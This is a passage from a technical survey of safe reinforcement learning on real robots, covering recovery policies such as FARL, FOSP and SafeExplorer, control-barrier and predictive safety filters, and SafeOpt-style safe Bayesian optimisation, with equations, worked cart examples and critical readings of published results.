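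Besides the energy-saving gait and two-legged balancing, the A1 learned to walk with its left and right feet close together. It did not fall in 29 minutes of training, and the distance between its feet shrank by 41%. The balancing controller was active for 6.8% of the steps in the first batch. With Recovery RL's critic, the robot did not fall either, but the recovery policy was active for 75.6% of the steps, which left little opportunity to learn. The researchers had trained that critic in simulation on a policy that sought out failures, so it overestimated the danger of an ordinary learner.

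The paper's main proposal was a check before control returns to the learning policy. A simplified physics model predicts the next few steps, and the balancing controller keeps control if the robot would soon cross a limit again. In simulation, extending the prediction from zero to 20 steps reduced falls from 551 to 204 and lowered the reward only slightly. Tightening the limits to the strictest setting reduced falls from 335 to 275 but cut the reward by more than half.

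The real robot could not compute the prediction fast enough, so the balancing controller kept control for one second each time. The hardware results therefore support the use of well-chosen limits and a good balancing controller, but provide little evidence about the predictive check. The researchers adjusted the limits on the real A1 while it followed a random policy. They also found that a controller based on a physics model worked better on the robot than a neural network trained in simulation, perhaps because it had fewer settings that could be wrong. In the two-legged task, the balancing controller was still active for 67.5% of the steps at the end of training, so the number of falls was low largely because the learning policy had control so little of the time.

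### FARL

The methods above mostly learned tasks from scratch. FARL, the method that Li and colleagues propose in *Failure-Aware RL*, is designed for refinement. It starts with three kinds of demonstrations:

- Task demonstrations show the robot completing the task.
- Recovery demonstrations show it avoiding or escaping a situation that is close to failure.
- Failure demonstrations show the movements that lead to a failure.

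The task policy and the recovery policy each learn by imitation and then improve through offline reinforcement learning. A world model, which is a network that predicts what happens next, learns from the task and failure demonstrations. It compresses the robot's observation into a short list of numbers $z$, predicts how $z$ changes after each action, and estimates whether a failure is occurring. Before the robot acts, the model simulates the current task policy for $H$ steps and adds up the predicted failures:

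$$C_H=\sum_{i=t}^{t+H}\gamma_{\text{risk}}^{\,i-t}\,C_\theta(z_i,a_i).$$

$C_\theta$ estimates the chance of failure at a single step. If the discounted sum of these estimates over the proposed action and the steps that follow exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. Suppose an arm is pushing a cup towards a wall, and the model predicts a failure chance of 0 for the proposed action, 0.1 for the next and 0.5 for the one after that. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total is $0+0.09+0.405$, or about 0.5. With a threshold of 0.4, the recovery policy would take over two steps before the likely collision.

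A safety critic has to be retrained when the task policy changes. FARL's world model simulates the current policy's behavior, so its predictions can adapt to policy changes without retraining if the model is accurate in the new situations. Li and colleagues freeze the world model and the recovery policy during refinement. They had too little failure data to update the recovery policy reliably, and found that freezing it made exploration safer.

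#### Tests on a Franka arm

The three real-robot tasks used a Franka Panda, a common research arm, with the policy choosing an action about five times a second. The arm had to push an object around a wall, push an object while a person moved a decorative flower into its path, and kick a ball towards a target on uneven turf without letting it roll out of bounds. Each method trained for 50 episodes per task. The baseline was Uni-O4, the same learning algorithm without the failure predictor or recovery policy.

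Li and colleagues report 73.1% fewer failures with FARL and an 11.3% improvement in performance. The failure figure counts individual time steps, not episodes, so a collision that lasts two seconds counts about ten times. Shorter collisions would lower it just as rarer ones would. The 11.3% matches FARL's average gain over its own starting policy, and does not measure an advantage over the baseline:

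| Task | Uni-O4, before and after | FARL, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Push around a wall | 343 → 369 | 350 → 364 |
| Push past a moving obstacle | 263 → 308 | 321 → 385 |
| Kick a ball | 513 → 616 | 579 → 639 |

The baseline improved by an average of 15%. FARL finished ahead on two tasks, but had also started ahead on them, and the final scores varied widely between attempts. The table supports only the conclusion that the robot had far fewer failures with FARL and still learned.

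People spent 30 to 60 minutes per task recording the demonstrations, some of which required deliberately guiding the arm into failure. Training lasted 50 episodes and so could add at most 50 failures, which makes the deliberate ones a substantial part of the total. They are probably gentler than accidental failures because a person controls the arm, but that helps little when the failure is a broken glass. Because the method requires these real failures, it can't be used where even one is unacceptable.

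#### FailureBench

Li and colleagues also built FailureBench, which has four simulated tasks. In each, a robot arm must either keep an object within bounds or avoid hitting something fragile with the object or the arm. During one million steps of refinement, FARL had 43.6% fewer failed episodes on average than Uni-O4. Li and colleagues then replaced parts of FARL to see which ones mattered. One variant used Recovery RL's critic instead of the world model. Another replaced the recovery policy with a search for a safe action, simulating many random action sequences in the world model. The table gives the average number of failed episodes.

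| Task | FARL | Recovery RL's critic | Search instead of recovery policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push within bounds | 951 | 1,251 | 1,112 |
| Kick a ball within bounds | 879 | 1,687 | 2,023 |
| Push a fragile object around a wall | 3,393 | 4,234 | 3,753 |
| Push past a vase | 1,915 | 2,175 | 2,229 |

Both parts mattered most in the ball task, where a mistake is hard to reverse once the ball is rolling. In the vase task, the differences were smaller than the variation between FARL's own runs.

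Even the full method left hundreds to thousands of failures. The real arm makes five decisions a second, so a million steps would take about 56 hours, and at that failure rate a person would have to intervene every one to four minutes. The hardware tests were too short to show whether the failure rate would fall to an acceptable level in a longer run.

Lagrangian PPO and CPO earned much less reward than FARL when they refined the same starting policies. On the first task, FARL reached a reward of 4,594, compared with 421 for Lagrangian PPO and 156 for CPO. Li and colleagues suspect that these two methods pull the policy away from what it learned offline. The comparison covers only reward, so it does not show whether the lower-scoring policies were safer.

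The paper also gives a proof that FARL's interventions improve learning, but the proof assumes much of its conclusion. It assumes that safe actions are, on average, better for the task than risky ones, and that the recovery policy's actions are as useful as other safe actions. But an arm that backs away from a wall may make no progress on its task. The argument is therefore more convincing for tasks where a failure ruins the attempt anyway than for tasks where the quickest route passes close to danger.

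### Learning the risk from camera images

FARL's predictor on the Franka worked with the positions of objects, which a separate vision program extracted from the camera. Cao, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *FOSP*, trained a world model directly on images. Their method has no recovery policy. A quantity $u(s)$ estimates the chance that the robot will violate a constraint at any later point in the episode, and the policy's goal depends on it:

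$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[(1-u(s))\,V_r(s)-u(s)\,V_c(s)\big].$$

$V_r$ and $V_c$ predict future reward and cost. At a risk of 0.1, the policy mainly optimises for high reward, and at 0.9 mainly for low cost. The full problem also requires zero predicted cost and, during offline training, keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour.

For refinement, FOSP freezes the offline policy and trains a new one alongside it. Both policies propose an action at every step, and the algorithm picks one at random, giving a higher probability to the action with more predicted reward and less predicted cost. The robot can therefore fall back on the old policy while the new one still performs poorly.

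Cao and colleagues tested this on a Franka arm that had to reach a target without touching obstacles, some of which were missing from its training data. They ran 20 tests in each of three new situations. The arm hit an obstacle in 50–60% of tests before refinement, 40–45% during refinement and 20–30% afterwards, while its success rate rose from 20–40% to 50–65%. The collision rate during refinement may be acceptable with light obstacles and slow movement, but not around people.

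The simulated tests suggest that the balance between safe and unsafe recordings matters as much as the amount of data. When most recordings were safe, the policy became aggressive and often violated the constraints, and when most were unsafe, it became too conservative to explore. Cao and colleagues attribute both problems to a world model that predicts costs poorly when trained on too few examples of one kind.

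### When the predictor or the recovery policy is wrong

If a predictor misses a danger, the recovery policy never starts. This is most likely with kinds of failure that are absent from the training data. FARL's world model, for example, may detect a collision with the wall but was not trained to detect a loose cable. A predictor can also raise false alarms, which keep the robot safe but let it learn little, as happened with Recovery RL's critic on the A1. Lowering the threshold reduces missed dangers but increases false alarms, and only a more accurate predictor can reduce both.

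Even a perfect warning of danger helps only if the recovery policy is more likely than the task policy to prevent a fall. Suppose the robot regains its balance in 95% of dangerous moments under the task policy, but in only 91% under the recovery policy. Switching to the recovery policy then raises the chance of a fall from 5% to 9%.

Daneshmand and colleagues compared recovery policies of different quality in simulated tests of SafeExplorer. A recovery policy took over whenever the robot left a hand-drawn region around its upright position, as in SLowRL. When they replayed the recovery policies from states the robots had reached, the policies for the planar runner and the Go1 succeeded at least 97% of the time. The policy for the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, succeeded only 70% to 91% of the time. The table gives the average number of falls over a full training run.

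| Method | Planar runner | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without recovery | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 9 | 3,586 | 12,859 |
| CPO | 17 | 838 | 37,364 |
| Recovery RL's learning rule | 1,298 | 51,987 | 1,753 |
| The A1 experiment's learning rule | 1,135 | 55,202 | 5,410 |
| SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 |

With the unreliable recovery policy, the two older rules led to more falls than PPO without protection. Both rules were adapted to use PPO, so these are not results for the original systems. On a fourth robot, Walker2D, poor recovery policies caused about three times as many falls as PPO and prevented the robot from learning its task. Daneshmand and colleagues advise measuring how often a recovery policy succeeds before relying on it in training.

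The recovery policy also affects what the task policy learns. Suppose a quadruped's task policy proposes a dangerous lean, and the recovery policy takes over and saves the robot. Recovery RL stores the proposed lean with the good outcome. Off-policy learning can use this record because proposing the lean does lead to a rescue while the recovery policy is present. However, PPO assumes that the task policy chose every recorded action, so the record distorts its update. FARL also refines its policy with PPO, but stores the recovery policy's action, which breaks the same assumption.

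SafeExplorer leaves the recovery steps out of the policy update:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[R\,\sum_{t}m_t\,\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

The factor $m_t$ is 1 at steps where the task policy is in control and 0 at steps where the recovery policy is. $R$ is the total reward of the episode, including any reward after an intervention. The update therefore reinforces or discourages only the task policy's own actions, based on the result of the whole episode. Daneshmand and colleagues prove that this gives the correct gradient for the two policies working together.

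Because this correction does not teach the robot to manage without help, SafeExplorer also trains the task policy to imitate the recovery policy, but only in interventions that succeeded. On the Ant, the full method reached the target performance in all ten runs, while variants without this selection reached it in at most two.

These results come from millions of simulated steps with an existing recovery policy, but training that policy also causes falls. When Daneshmand and colleagues included those falls in the total for a single training run, SafeExplorer's advantage over PPO shrank from 255-fold to 21-fold on the planar runner, from 43-fold to 2-fold on the Ant, and from 21-fold to about 3-fold on the Go1. Training the recovery policy in simulation avoids the physical damage, but the laboratory must then test whether the policy still works on the real robot.

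Better prediction would not prevent every remaining accident. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that in most of their tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred. The critic had detected the danger, but the recovery policy could not avert it. They suggest that the robot could ask a person for help at that point. This would work for an arm moving slowly towards a glass, but not for a quadruped that is already falling.

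## Filters that correct unsafe actions

A recovery policy takes over once the robot is close to danger, which may be too late. A **safety filter** checks every action before the robot carries it out. If the robot could still stay safe after the policy's proposed action, the filter passes that action on unchanged. Otherwise, it substitutes the closest action that meets this condition. The protection depends on prior knowledge, usually a model of how the robot moves and a list of what it must avoid, rather than on what the policy has learned, so the learning algorithm can update the policy freely.

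### States from which the robot can still stop

A filter needs to check more than whether the next state is safe. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) explains that an action that breaks no rule now can still lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable. For example, a cart moving towards a wall at 1 metre per second has not hit anything when it is 10 centimetres away, but it will crash if it needs 25 centimetres to stop.

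The filter therefore keeps the robot inside a smaller set of states. From each of them, at least one available action keeps the robot in the set, so it can stay there indefinitely. For a cart at distance $d$ from the wall, moving towards it at speed $v$ with maximum braking $a$, the set is

$$d\;\ge\;\frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

A cart that brakes at 2 m/s² must start braking at least 0.25 metres from the wall if it is moving at 1 m/s, but at 0.2 m/s it can wait until it is 1 centimetre away. The set of safe states therefore depends on the cart's speed as well as its distance from the wall.

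This margin is reliable only if the model is accurate. If the real brakes slow the cart at only 1.5 m/s², a cart that starts braking at 0.25 metres hits the wall at 0.5 m/s. If 0.1 seconds pass between the measurement and the braking, the cart travels another 10 centimetres at full speed.

| Real braking | Delay | Distance needed from 1 m/s | Speed at the wall if the filter brakes at 0.25 m |
|---|---|---|---|
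| 2 m/s² | none | 0.25 m | 0 |
| 1.5 m/s² | none | 0.33 m | 0.50 m/s |
| 2 m/s² | 0.1 s | 0.35 m | 0.63 m/s |
| 1.5 m/s² | 0.1 s | 0.43 m | 0.74 m/s |

An engineer who knows only that the cart brakes at 1.5 m/s² or more, with a delay of at most 0.1 seconds, has to allow 0.43 metres for stopping. If the cart has good brakes and no delay, it will always slow down 18 centimetres earlier than necessary.

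### The barrier condition

A filter that waited until the last moment would have to brake as hard as possible. A **control barrier function** makes the correction gradual. It is a function $h$ of the state that is zero or positive inside the safe set and negative outside. For the cart, $h=d-v^2/(2a)$, the distance left over after an emergency stop. The filter requires

$$\dot h\;\ge\;-\alpha h,$$

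where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive number that the designer chooses. The leftover distance may shrink, but ever more slowly as it runs out, and at zero it may not shrink at all. To qualify as a barrier function, $h$ must leave the robot at least one action that meets the condition in every safe state. The cart always has one, because full braking keeps $h$ constant.

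At every time step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

$$\min_{u}\;\|u-u_{\pi}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(s,u)\ge-\alpha h(s).$$

Here $u_\pi$ is the action that the policy proposes in state $s$, and $u$ is the action that the robot carries out. If $u$ is the cart's acceleration towards the wall, the condition becomes $u\le a(\alpha h/v-1)$. With $a=2$, $\alpha=4$ and a speed of 1 m/s, it gives these limits:

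| Distance to the wall | $h$ | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 m | 0.50 m | 2 m/s² |
| 0.50 m | 0.25 m | 0 |
| 0.375 m | 0.125 m | −1 m/s² |
| 0.25 m | 0 | −2 m/s² |

At 0.375 metres, the filter replaces a proposed acceleration of 1 m/s² with braking at 1 m/s², but leaves proposed braking at 1.5 m/s² unchanged. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the filter intervene earlier and more gently.

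The condition assumes continuous correction, whereas a cart that receives 50 commands a second travels 2 centimetres between them. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, work out what remains of the guarantee for a simplified robot whose velocity the policy sets directly. After $k$ steps of length $\Delta t$,

$$h_k\;\ge\;(1-\alpha\Delta t)^k\,h_0-\frac{\mu(\Delta t)}{\alpha\,\Delta t}.$$

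The last term comes from approximating $h$ as linear within each step, and $\mu$ is the largest resulting error. The term approaches zero as the steps get shorter. At any real step length it permits a small violation, which a designer can offset by adding a little extra distance.

### An early filter learned from data

Someone has to derive $h$ from a model of the robot. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, tried to learn the correction from recordings instead. They tracked a safety signal $c$, such as how close an object is to a boundary, which has to stay below a limit $C$. A small neural network $g$ learned how strongly each part of the action $a$ changes the signal by the next step:

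$$c(s')\;\approx\;c(s)+g(s)^{\top}a.$$

Because the prediction is linear in the action, the smallest correction has an exact formula, which takes three lines of code:

$$a_{\text{safe}}=a_\pi-\lambda\,g(s),\qquad \lambda=\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{g(s)^{\top}a_\pi+c(s)-C}{g(s)^{\top}g(s)}\right).$$

In four simulated tasks, with a ball or a spaceship that had to stay within boundaries, the learner broke no constraints in ten runs per task. The same algorithm with penalties for approaching the boundary kept breaking them. But the network $g$ had first learned from 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, some of which could end in a violation. A real robot would need protection during those episodes. Dalal and colleagues also found that the network's accuracy did not reliably indicate safety, because recording episodes that each repeated a single random action improved its predictions but made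 its corrections worse.

The method looks only one step ahead. At 50 decisions a second, it would react to the wall when the cart is 2 centimetres away, but the cart needs 25 centimetres to stop. Dalal and colleagues dealt with momentum by starting corrections a little before the real boundary, which works at the speeds the designer chose the margin for. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, later tried the method on a simulated drone with twelve state variables, and it failed to learn the task.

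### Checking that a backup plan exists

A **predictive safety filter** looks further ahead and does not need a formula for the safe set. Before the robot acts, the filter searches for a plan that starts with the proposed action, or something close to it, and ends in a state known to be safe. Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021), in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, write the search as

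$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\;\|u_0-u_\pi\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{i+1}=f(x_i,u_i),\quad x_i\in\mathcal X,\quad u_i\in\mathcal U,\quad x_N\in\mathcal S_f.$$

The model $f$ predicts each state $x_{i+1}$ of the plan from the one before. Every state must lie in the allowed set $\mathcal X$, every action in the set of possible actions $\mathcal U$, and the last state in a **terminal set** $\mathcal S_f$, where a simple controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely. The robot carries out only the first action, and then the filter plans again.

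When the search finds no plan, *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018) has the robot follow the rest of the last plan that worked. That plan still ends in the terminal set, so if the model is right, the robot always has a safe way to continue.

For the cart, the terminal set can be any standstill in front of the wall. Stopping from 1 m/s takes half a second, or 25 steps at 50 decisions a second. A filter that planned only ten steps ahead could not approve speeds above 0.4 m/s, even in an empty hall. A longer plan takes more computing time at every step, so designers also try to enlarge the terminal set. Tearle and colleagues did this for a miniature race car, using a terminal set of states near the middle of the track, facing forwards, from which a simple controller can follow the centre line. The filter kept the car on the track when it was driven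 aggressively by people and by a neural network trained on demonstrations.

Some filters test one fixed backup manoeuvre instead of searching for a plan. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), a review of three such designs, notes that they are short-sighted because they evaluate the policy by what would happen if the backup took over. For example, if a cart's policy is about to turn away from a wall but the backup can only brake, the filter will slow the cart even though the turn would have been safe.

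### Offering the policy only safe actions

Another approach is to let the policy choose only from safe actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024) develops one such method, ATACOM, and applies it to the air hockey robot whose success rate rose from 12% to 71% on the real table.

The method starts from a constraint $k(s)\le 0$ and adds a slack variable $\mu\ge 0$, which measures the remaining room:

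$$k(s)+\mu=0.$$

For a robot driving around a circular obstacle, $\mu$ is the distance to the obstacle's edge. All the pairs of $s$ and $\mu$ that satisfy the equation form a surface, the **constraint manifold**. A robot that moves along this surface stays safe, because $\mu$ never becomes negative. The permitted movements are those that satisfy

$$J_k(s)\,\dot s+\alpha(\mu)\,u_\mu=0,$$

where $J_k$ describes how the constraint changes as the robot moves, and $\alpha(\mu)u_\mu$ is the rate at which the slack changes. The function $\alpha$ falls to zero as the slack runs out. The policy's output is a set of coordinates for choosing among these movements. Far from the obstacle, the coordinates can produce motion in any direction. Close to it, the same output produces less and less movement towards the obstacle, while the robot can still move freely around it. Even purely random outputs therefore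 give safe movements, as long as the model is right and a safe movement exists.

On the real table, a KUKA arm had to satisfy 21 constraints covering its joint angles, the height of its mallet, wrist and elbow, and the edges of the table. A second robot with a vacuum gripper put the puck back after each shot. A critic trained in simulation can make the policy worse, so Liu and colleagues first ran the old policy for 100 episodes and retrained only the critic. After 500 episodes, the policy still scored less often than at the start. By 3,000 episodes, it scored far more often than a hand-built planning program, which scored on 30% of attempts but hit the puck harder.

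This is strong evidence for filtering on hardware, because the arm could keep practising even though the policy got worse for hundreds of episodes. In the evaluation episodes, the largest violation of any constraint was close to zero. Those episodes ran in blocks of 100 after every 500 training episodes, so they are only indirect evidence about training. In simulation, where the researchers counted every training episode, the arm broke a constraint in 0.1% of them. The researchers attribute these violations mainly to the rate of 50 decisions a second and to small errors in following the commands.

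ATACOM was also tested with the wrong top speed for the simulated arm. When the assumed speed was too low, the arm generally broke fewer constraints but played worse. When it was too high, ATACOM commanded movements that the arm could not make, and violations increased. If the robot's limits are uncertain, it is therefore safer to underestimate what it can do, as with the cart's brakes.

ATACOM accounts for only the current step, so a robot among moving obstacles can make a safe move every time and still end up surrounded. Liu, in *robot reinforcement learning safety in real world applications*, compares this to prey that avoids each predator individually until the group traps it.

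### How a filter changes what the policy learns

When a filter replaces an action, the choice of what to record is the same as with a recovery policy. For on-policy methods such as PPO, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues store the proposed action with the result that followed, treating the filter as part of the robot's environment. Off-policy methods can also store the corrected action and learn from the filter as if it were an expert.

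When training records the proposed action, the reward doesn't show how bad that action was. At 0.375 metres from the wall, the cart's filter changes every proposal above −1 m/s² to −1. Whether the policy proposes holding its speed or accelerating as hard as it can, the cart does the same thing and earns the same reward, so training doesn't steer the policy toward the milder mistake. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this **action aliasing**. They compare two ways to train with a filter. One treats the filter as part of the environment. The other builds it into the policy, so the algorithm calculates how a small change in the proposal would affect the corrected action. In the cart's case it would have no effect, so the learning signal disappears. Their experiments confirm that aliasing does more harm when the filter is inside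 the policy.

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward proportional to the square of the correction. Holding speed then reduces the cart's reward by 1 unit and accelerating at 2 m/s² reduces it by 9, so training can distinguish the two actions. Markgraf and colleagues added a similar penalty to the version with the filter inside the policy. With the penalty, that version matched or outperformed the other version in a range of tasks.

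The penalty also affects how much the policy relies on its filter. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained a simulated Crazyflie, a palm-sized drone, to fly a figure of eight with a predictive safety filter. The highest possible score was 250.

| Training | Score with the filter | Score after removing it | Training steps that broke a constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 200 | 222 | 82.8% |
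| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 213 | 11 | 0.23% |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214 | 31 | 0.22% |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 211 | 211 | 0.22% |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202 | 202 | 0.22% |

With a small penalty, the policy relied on the filter for safety and could hardly fly without it. With a penalty weight of 10, it flew just as well without the filter but still broke constraints, so the researchers advise leaving the filter on. The drone without a filter broke constraints so often partly because the path it had to follow ran outside the permitted area.

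Training with the filter also let the drone pass a score of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps, because it spent no time exploring states that it would never be allowed to enter. Each step took about five times as long to compute, but this matters less on a real robot, where practice is the main constraint. The researchers then flew real drones with policies trained in simulation. Training with the filter raised the score by 20% over training without any safeguard, but by only 1.5% over training with a simple penalty for violations.

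A filter that changes actions as little as possible can also leave a robot stuck. If the goal lies directly behind a round obstacle, the policy steers the robot straight ahead, and the filter's smallest safe change is to stop it at the edge. While the robot is stuck, the learner keeps collecting the same useless data. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) lists such resting points and endless loops among the side effects of barrier filters. In numerical tests, tuning the controller and the filter together removed the resting points, though only for systems with linear dynamics.

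*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a learner trained with a safety filter can still find the best policy that satisfies the constraints. The proof concerns what is possible in the long run, so learning may still be slow. It also doesn't help if the filter is too cautious. For example, a cart that must always brake 0.43 metres from the wall cannot discover that 0.25 metres would have been enough.

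### CBF-RL: filtering only in simulation

Yang and colleagues propose CBF-RL, which trains a policy with a barrier filter in simulation and then runs it on the robot without the filter. They argue that a humanoid has too little computing power and too noisy an estimate of its own state to run a filter reliably. Because the policy does not learn on hardware, CBF-RL is a form of zero-shot transfer and does not make refinement safe.

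During training, the policy proposes a velocity, the filter corrects it, and the simulated robot carries out the corrected version. The reward contains an additional term:

$$r_{\text{cbf}}=\min\big(\nabla h^{\top}v_\pi+\alpha h,\;0\big)+\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|v_\pi-v_{\text{safe}}\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)-1.$$

The first part is negative when the proposed velocity $v_\pi$ violates the barrier condition, and its magnitude is proportional to the violation. The rest approaches −1 as $v_\pi$ moves away from the corrected velocity $v_{\text{safe}}$, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly. A policy that never needs correction receives no penalty.

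Yang and colleagues tested the two ingredients separately on a simulated point that had to reach a goal among obstacles, with 1,000 random layouts.

| Training | Success with the filter | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither ingredient | – | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward term only | – | 91.9% |
| Both | 99.0% | 92.7% |

A policy trained with only the filter did worse once the filter was removed than a policy trained without one, since it had never experienced the results of its own mistakes. Most of the improvement in performance without the filter came from the reward term. Training with the filter added less than one percentage point in this test and about four when random disturbances pushed the point. The filter's clearer benefits were that it made training faster and prevented violations during it.

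For the Unitree G1 humanoid, the barrier functions used simple geometry instead of a full model of the robot. One measured the distance between the robot's body and the nearest obstacle, which a camera program approximated as a cylinder. The other measured the distance from the swinging foot to the front of the next stair. The real robot steered around obstacles even when its operator commanded it to walk into them. It also climbed stairs 30 centimetres high without seeing them, while a robot running a policy trained without the barrier terms caught its feet and stumbled. Yang and colleagues also changed the rewards for lifting the feet, so the barrier may not account for the whole difference. They give no success rates for the real robot.

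If engineers refined such a policy on the robot, each update could weaken the caution it had learned, and no filter would catch the resulting unsafe actions. Other hardware tests also support keeping a filter on. In *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026) ran a policy trained with safety constraints on a real Unitree H1 humanoid. The policy alone broke its limits 10.04 times a second, and adding a barrier filter that ran on the robot reduced this to 0.80. This is still 48 violations a minute, although in theory the filter should prevent them all.

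### What the filter has to know

When a filter falls short of its safety guarantee in practice, the cause is usually an inaccurate model. Robust filters allow for model error, but only up to a stated bound. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured a maximum prediction error of 0.127 for the real drone, about six times the maximum for their simulated drone. They considered the largest errors outliers and designed the filter for errors up to 0.052, so the guarantee does not hold when the error is larger. They also softened the constraints, which lets the filter accept a small violation when it finds no plan without one.

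Without such a provision, a small error can carry the robot just outside the region where a safe plan exists, leaving the filter's search with no solution. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, address this by adding a second optimisation problem that always has a solution and steers the robot back towards that region. They demonstrated the method only in numerical examples. A learned model with uncertainty estimates could tighten the error bound as the robot gathers data.

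A filter also depends on accurate information about where obstacles are and how they move. Liu and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot among six obstacles that could move as fast as the robot. When it was given their exact velocities, the robot reached its target without a collision in all 1,000 episodes. It succeeded in 87% when it had to estimate the velocities from noisy positions, and in 53% when it treated the obstacles as stationary. With ten obstacles, the success rate was 90% even with exact velocities, because sometimes no available action could prevent a collision. A filter also offers no protection against hazards missing from its constraints, such as a cable on the floor.

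More filters can cover more hazards, but they take more computing time. With a single barrier condition, the correction has an exact formula. Several conditions normally require a numerical solver at each step, which is why Yang and colleagues used only one at a time. *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (2025) presents a faster calculation that, in a two-dimensional simulation, makes CBF-RL practical with several obstacles and walls at once.

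Some rules are hard to write as a formula. In earlier work that Liu and colleagues describe, a mobile robot held a cup vertically while it avoided a person in the same workspace. A filter can enforce "keep the cup vertical" because it is a limit on an angle, but "do not spill" also depends on how full the cup is, how sharply the robot accelerates and how the liquid moves, all of which the robot may be able to judge only from camera images. *CrossSafe* (2026) describes recent filters that work on a neural network's internal representation of what the robot observes, and others that accept constraints in ordinary language. These filters can express more rules, but a network has to learn from data which states are dangerous, so they can miss dangers and raise false alarms, as a safety critic can.

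## Exploring only where a learned model is confident

A safety filter with a fixed error bound stays equally restrictive even after a thousand stops have shown that a cart's brakes are strong. Methods based on **model uncertainty** use the data from those stops. They begin with behaviour that is already safe, fit a model to the robot's measurements, and estimate the model's uncertainty about behaviour the robot has not tried. The robot may try something new only if the worst outcome in the predicted range is acceptable. As data accumulate, the uncertainty shrinks and the robot is allowed to try more.

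### A safe set that grows

Early work applied this idea to real robots by adjusting only a few numbers. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) tuned the controller of a small commercial quadrotor, the Parrot AR.Drone 2.0. The controller tilts the drone in response to its position error and its speed, and two numbers called **gains** set how strongly it reacts to each. Bad gains make the drone unstable. In each trial, the drone had five seconds to move one metre, and a score $J(a)$ measured how well it did with the gains $a$.

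Bayesian optimisation suits problems like this, in which trials are expensive and computation between trials is cheap. It fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses the model to choose the next trial. The usual model is a **Gaussian process**, which treats the scores of different gains as normally distributed and correlated, with a higher correlation for gains that are closer together. It gives both a prediction $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for gains that nobody has tried. After a single noise-free trial with score $y$, these are

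$$\mu(a)=\rho(a)\,y,\qquad \sigma(a)=\sigma_0\sqrt{1-\rho(a)^2}.$$

Here $\rho(a)$ is the correlation between the gains $a$ and the tested ones, and $\sigma_0$ is the standard deviation before any trial, when the prediction is zero everywhere. With more trials, the calculation follows the same principle but requires matrix algebra.

Sui and colleagues turned such predictions into a safety rule in 2015, with an algorithm called **SafeOpt**. In the version that flew on the drone, gains are in the safe set if

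$$\mu(a)-\beta\,\sigma(a)\;\ge\;J_{\min},$$

where $J_{\min}$ is the lowest acceptable score. With $\beta=2$, the setting on the drone, a normally distributed score falls below the left side only about 2% of the time.

Suppose the lowest acceptable score is 0, $\sigma_0$ is 1, and the first flight scores 1. With the correlation function from the drone experiment, the predictions for changes to one gain are:

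| Change from the tested gain | Prediction $\mu$ | Standard deviation $\sigma$ | $\mu-2\sigma$ | In the safe set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.34 | Yes |
| 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.53 | −0.22 | No |
| 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.88 | −1.27 | No |

The drone may change the gain by 0.01 but not by 0.02, although the prediction for 0.02 is well above the limit. If it flies with a change of 0.01 and scores 1 again, the lower bound for 0.02 rises to 0.45, which adds that gain to the safe set.

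For each trial, SafeOpt considers the safe combinations of gains that might be the best or might enlarge the safe set, and picks the one with the most uncertain score. On the drone it could choose from 10,000 combinations, and the experimenters deliberately included some that were certain to crash it. None of the 30 flights scored below the limit, and the final gains moved the drone quickly and smoothly. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have started with the most uncertain of all 10,000 combinations, which was unstable.

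Gains that earn a good overall score can still be unsafe. High gains, for example, may keep the drone close to its target on average but make it overshoot or demand more than its motors can deliver. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) therefore models each safety requirement separately, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle during a flight. Gains must meet every requirement under these models before the drone tries them. The method can also carry knowledge from one flying speed to another by treating speed as an extra input to the Gaussian process.

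### Why it handles only a few parameters

On the drone, each gain had a range of 0.7, and under the Gaussian process model a change of 0.05 to 0.1 could change the score a lot. Covering the range in steps of 0.05 takes 14 trials for one gain, 196 for two and 7.5 million for six. SafeOpt doesn't need to cover the whole range, but its safe set spreads only from tested gains to their neighbours, and a neural-network policy typically has thousands of parameters or more.

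SafeOpt also discards most of the data from each trial. It reduced each flight of 350 time steps to one score. Wendl and colleagues criticise safe Bayesian optimisation for ignoring the step-by-step structure of the problem. Engineers can instead fit a model of the robot's motion to the data from every time step and use it to predict the results of any policy, however many parameters it has.

### From controller gains to neural-network policies

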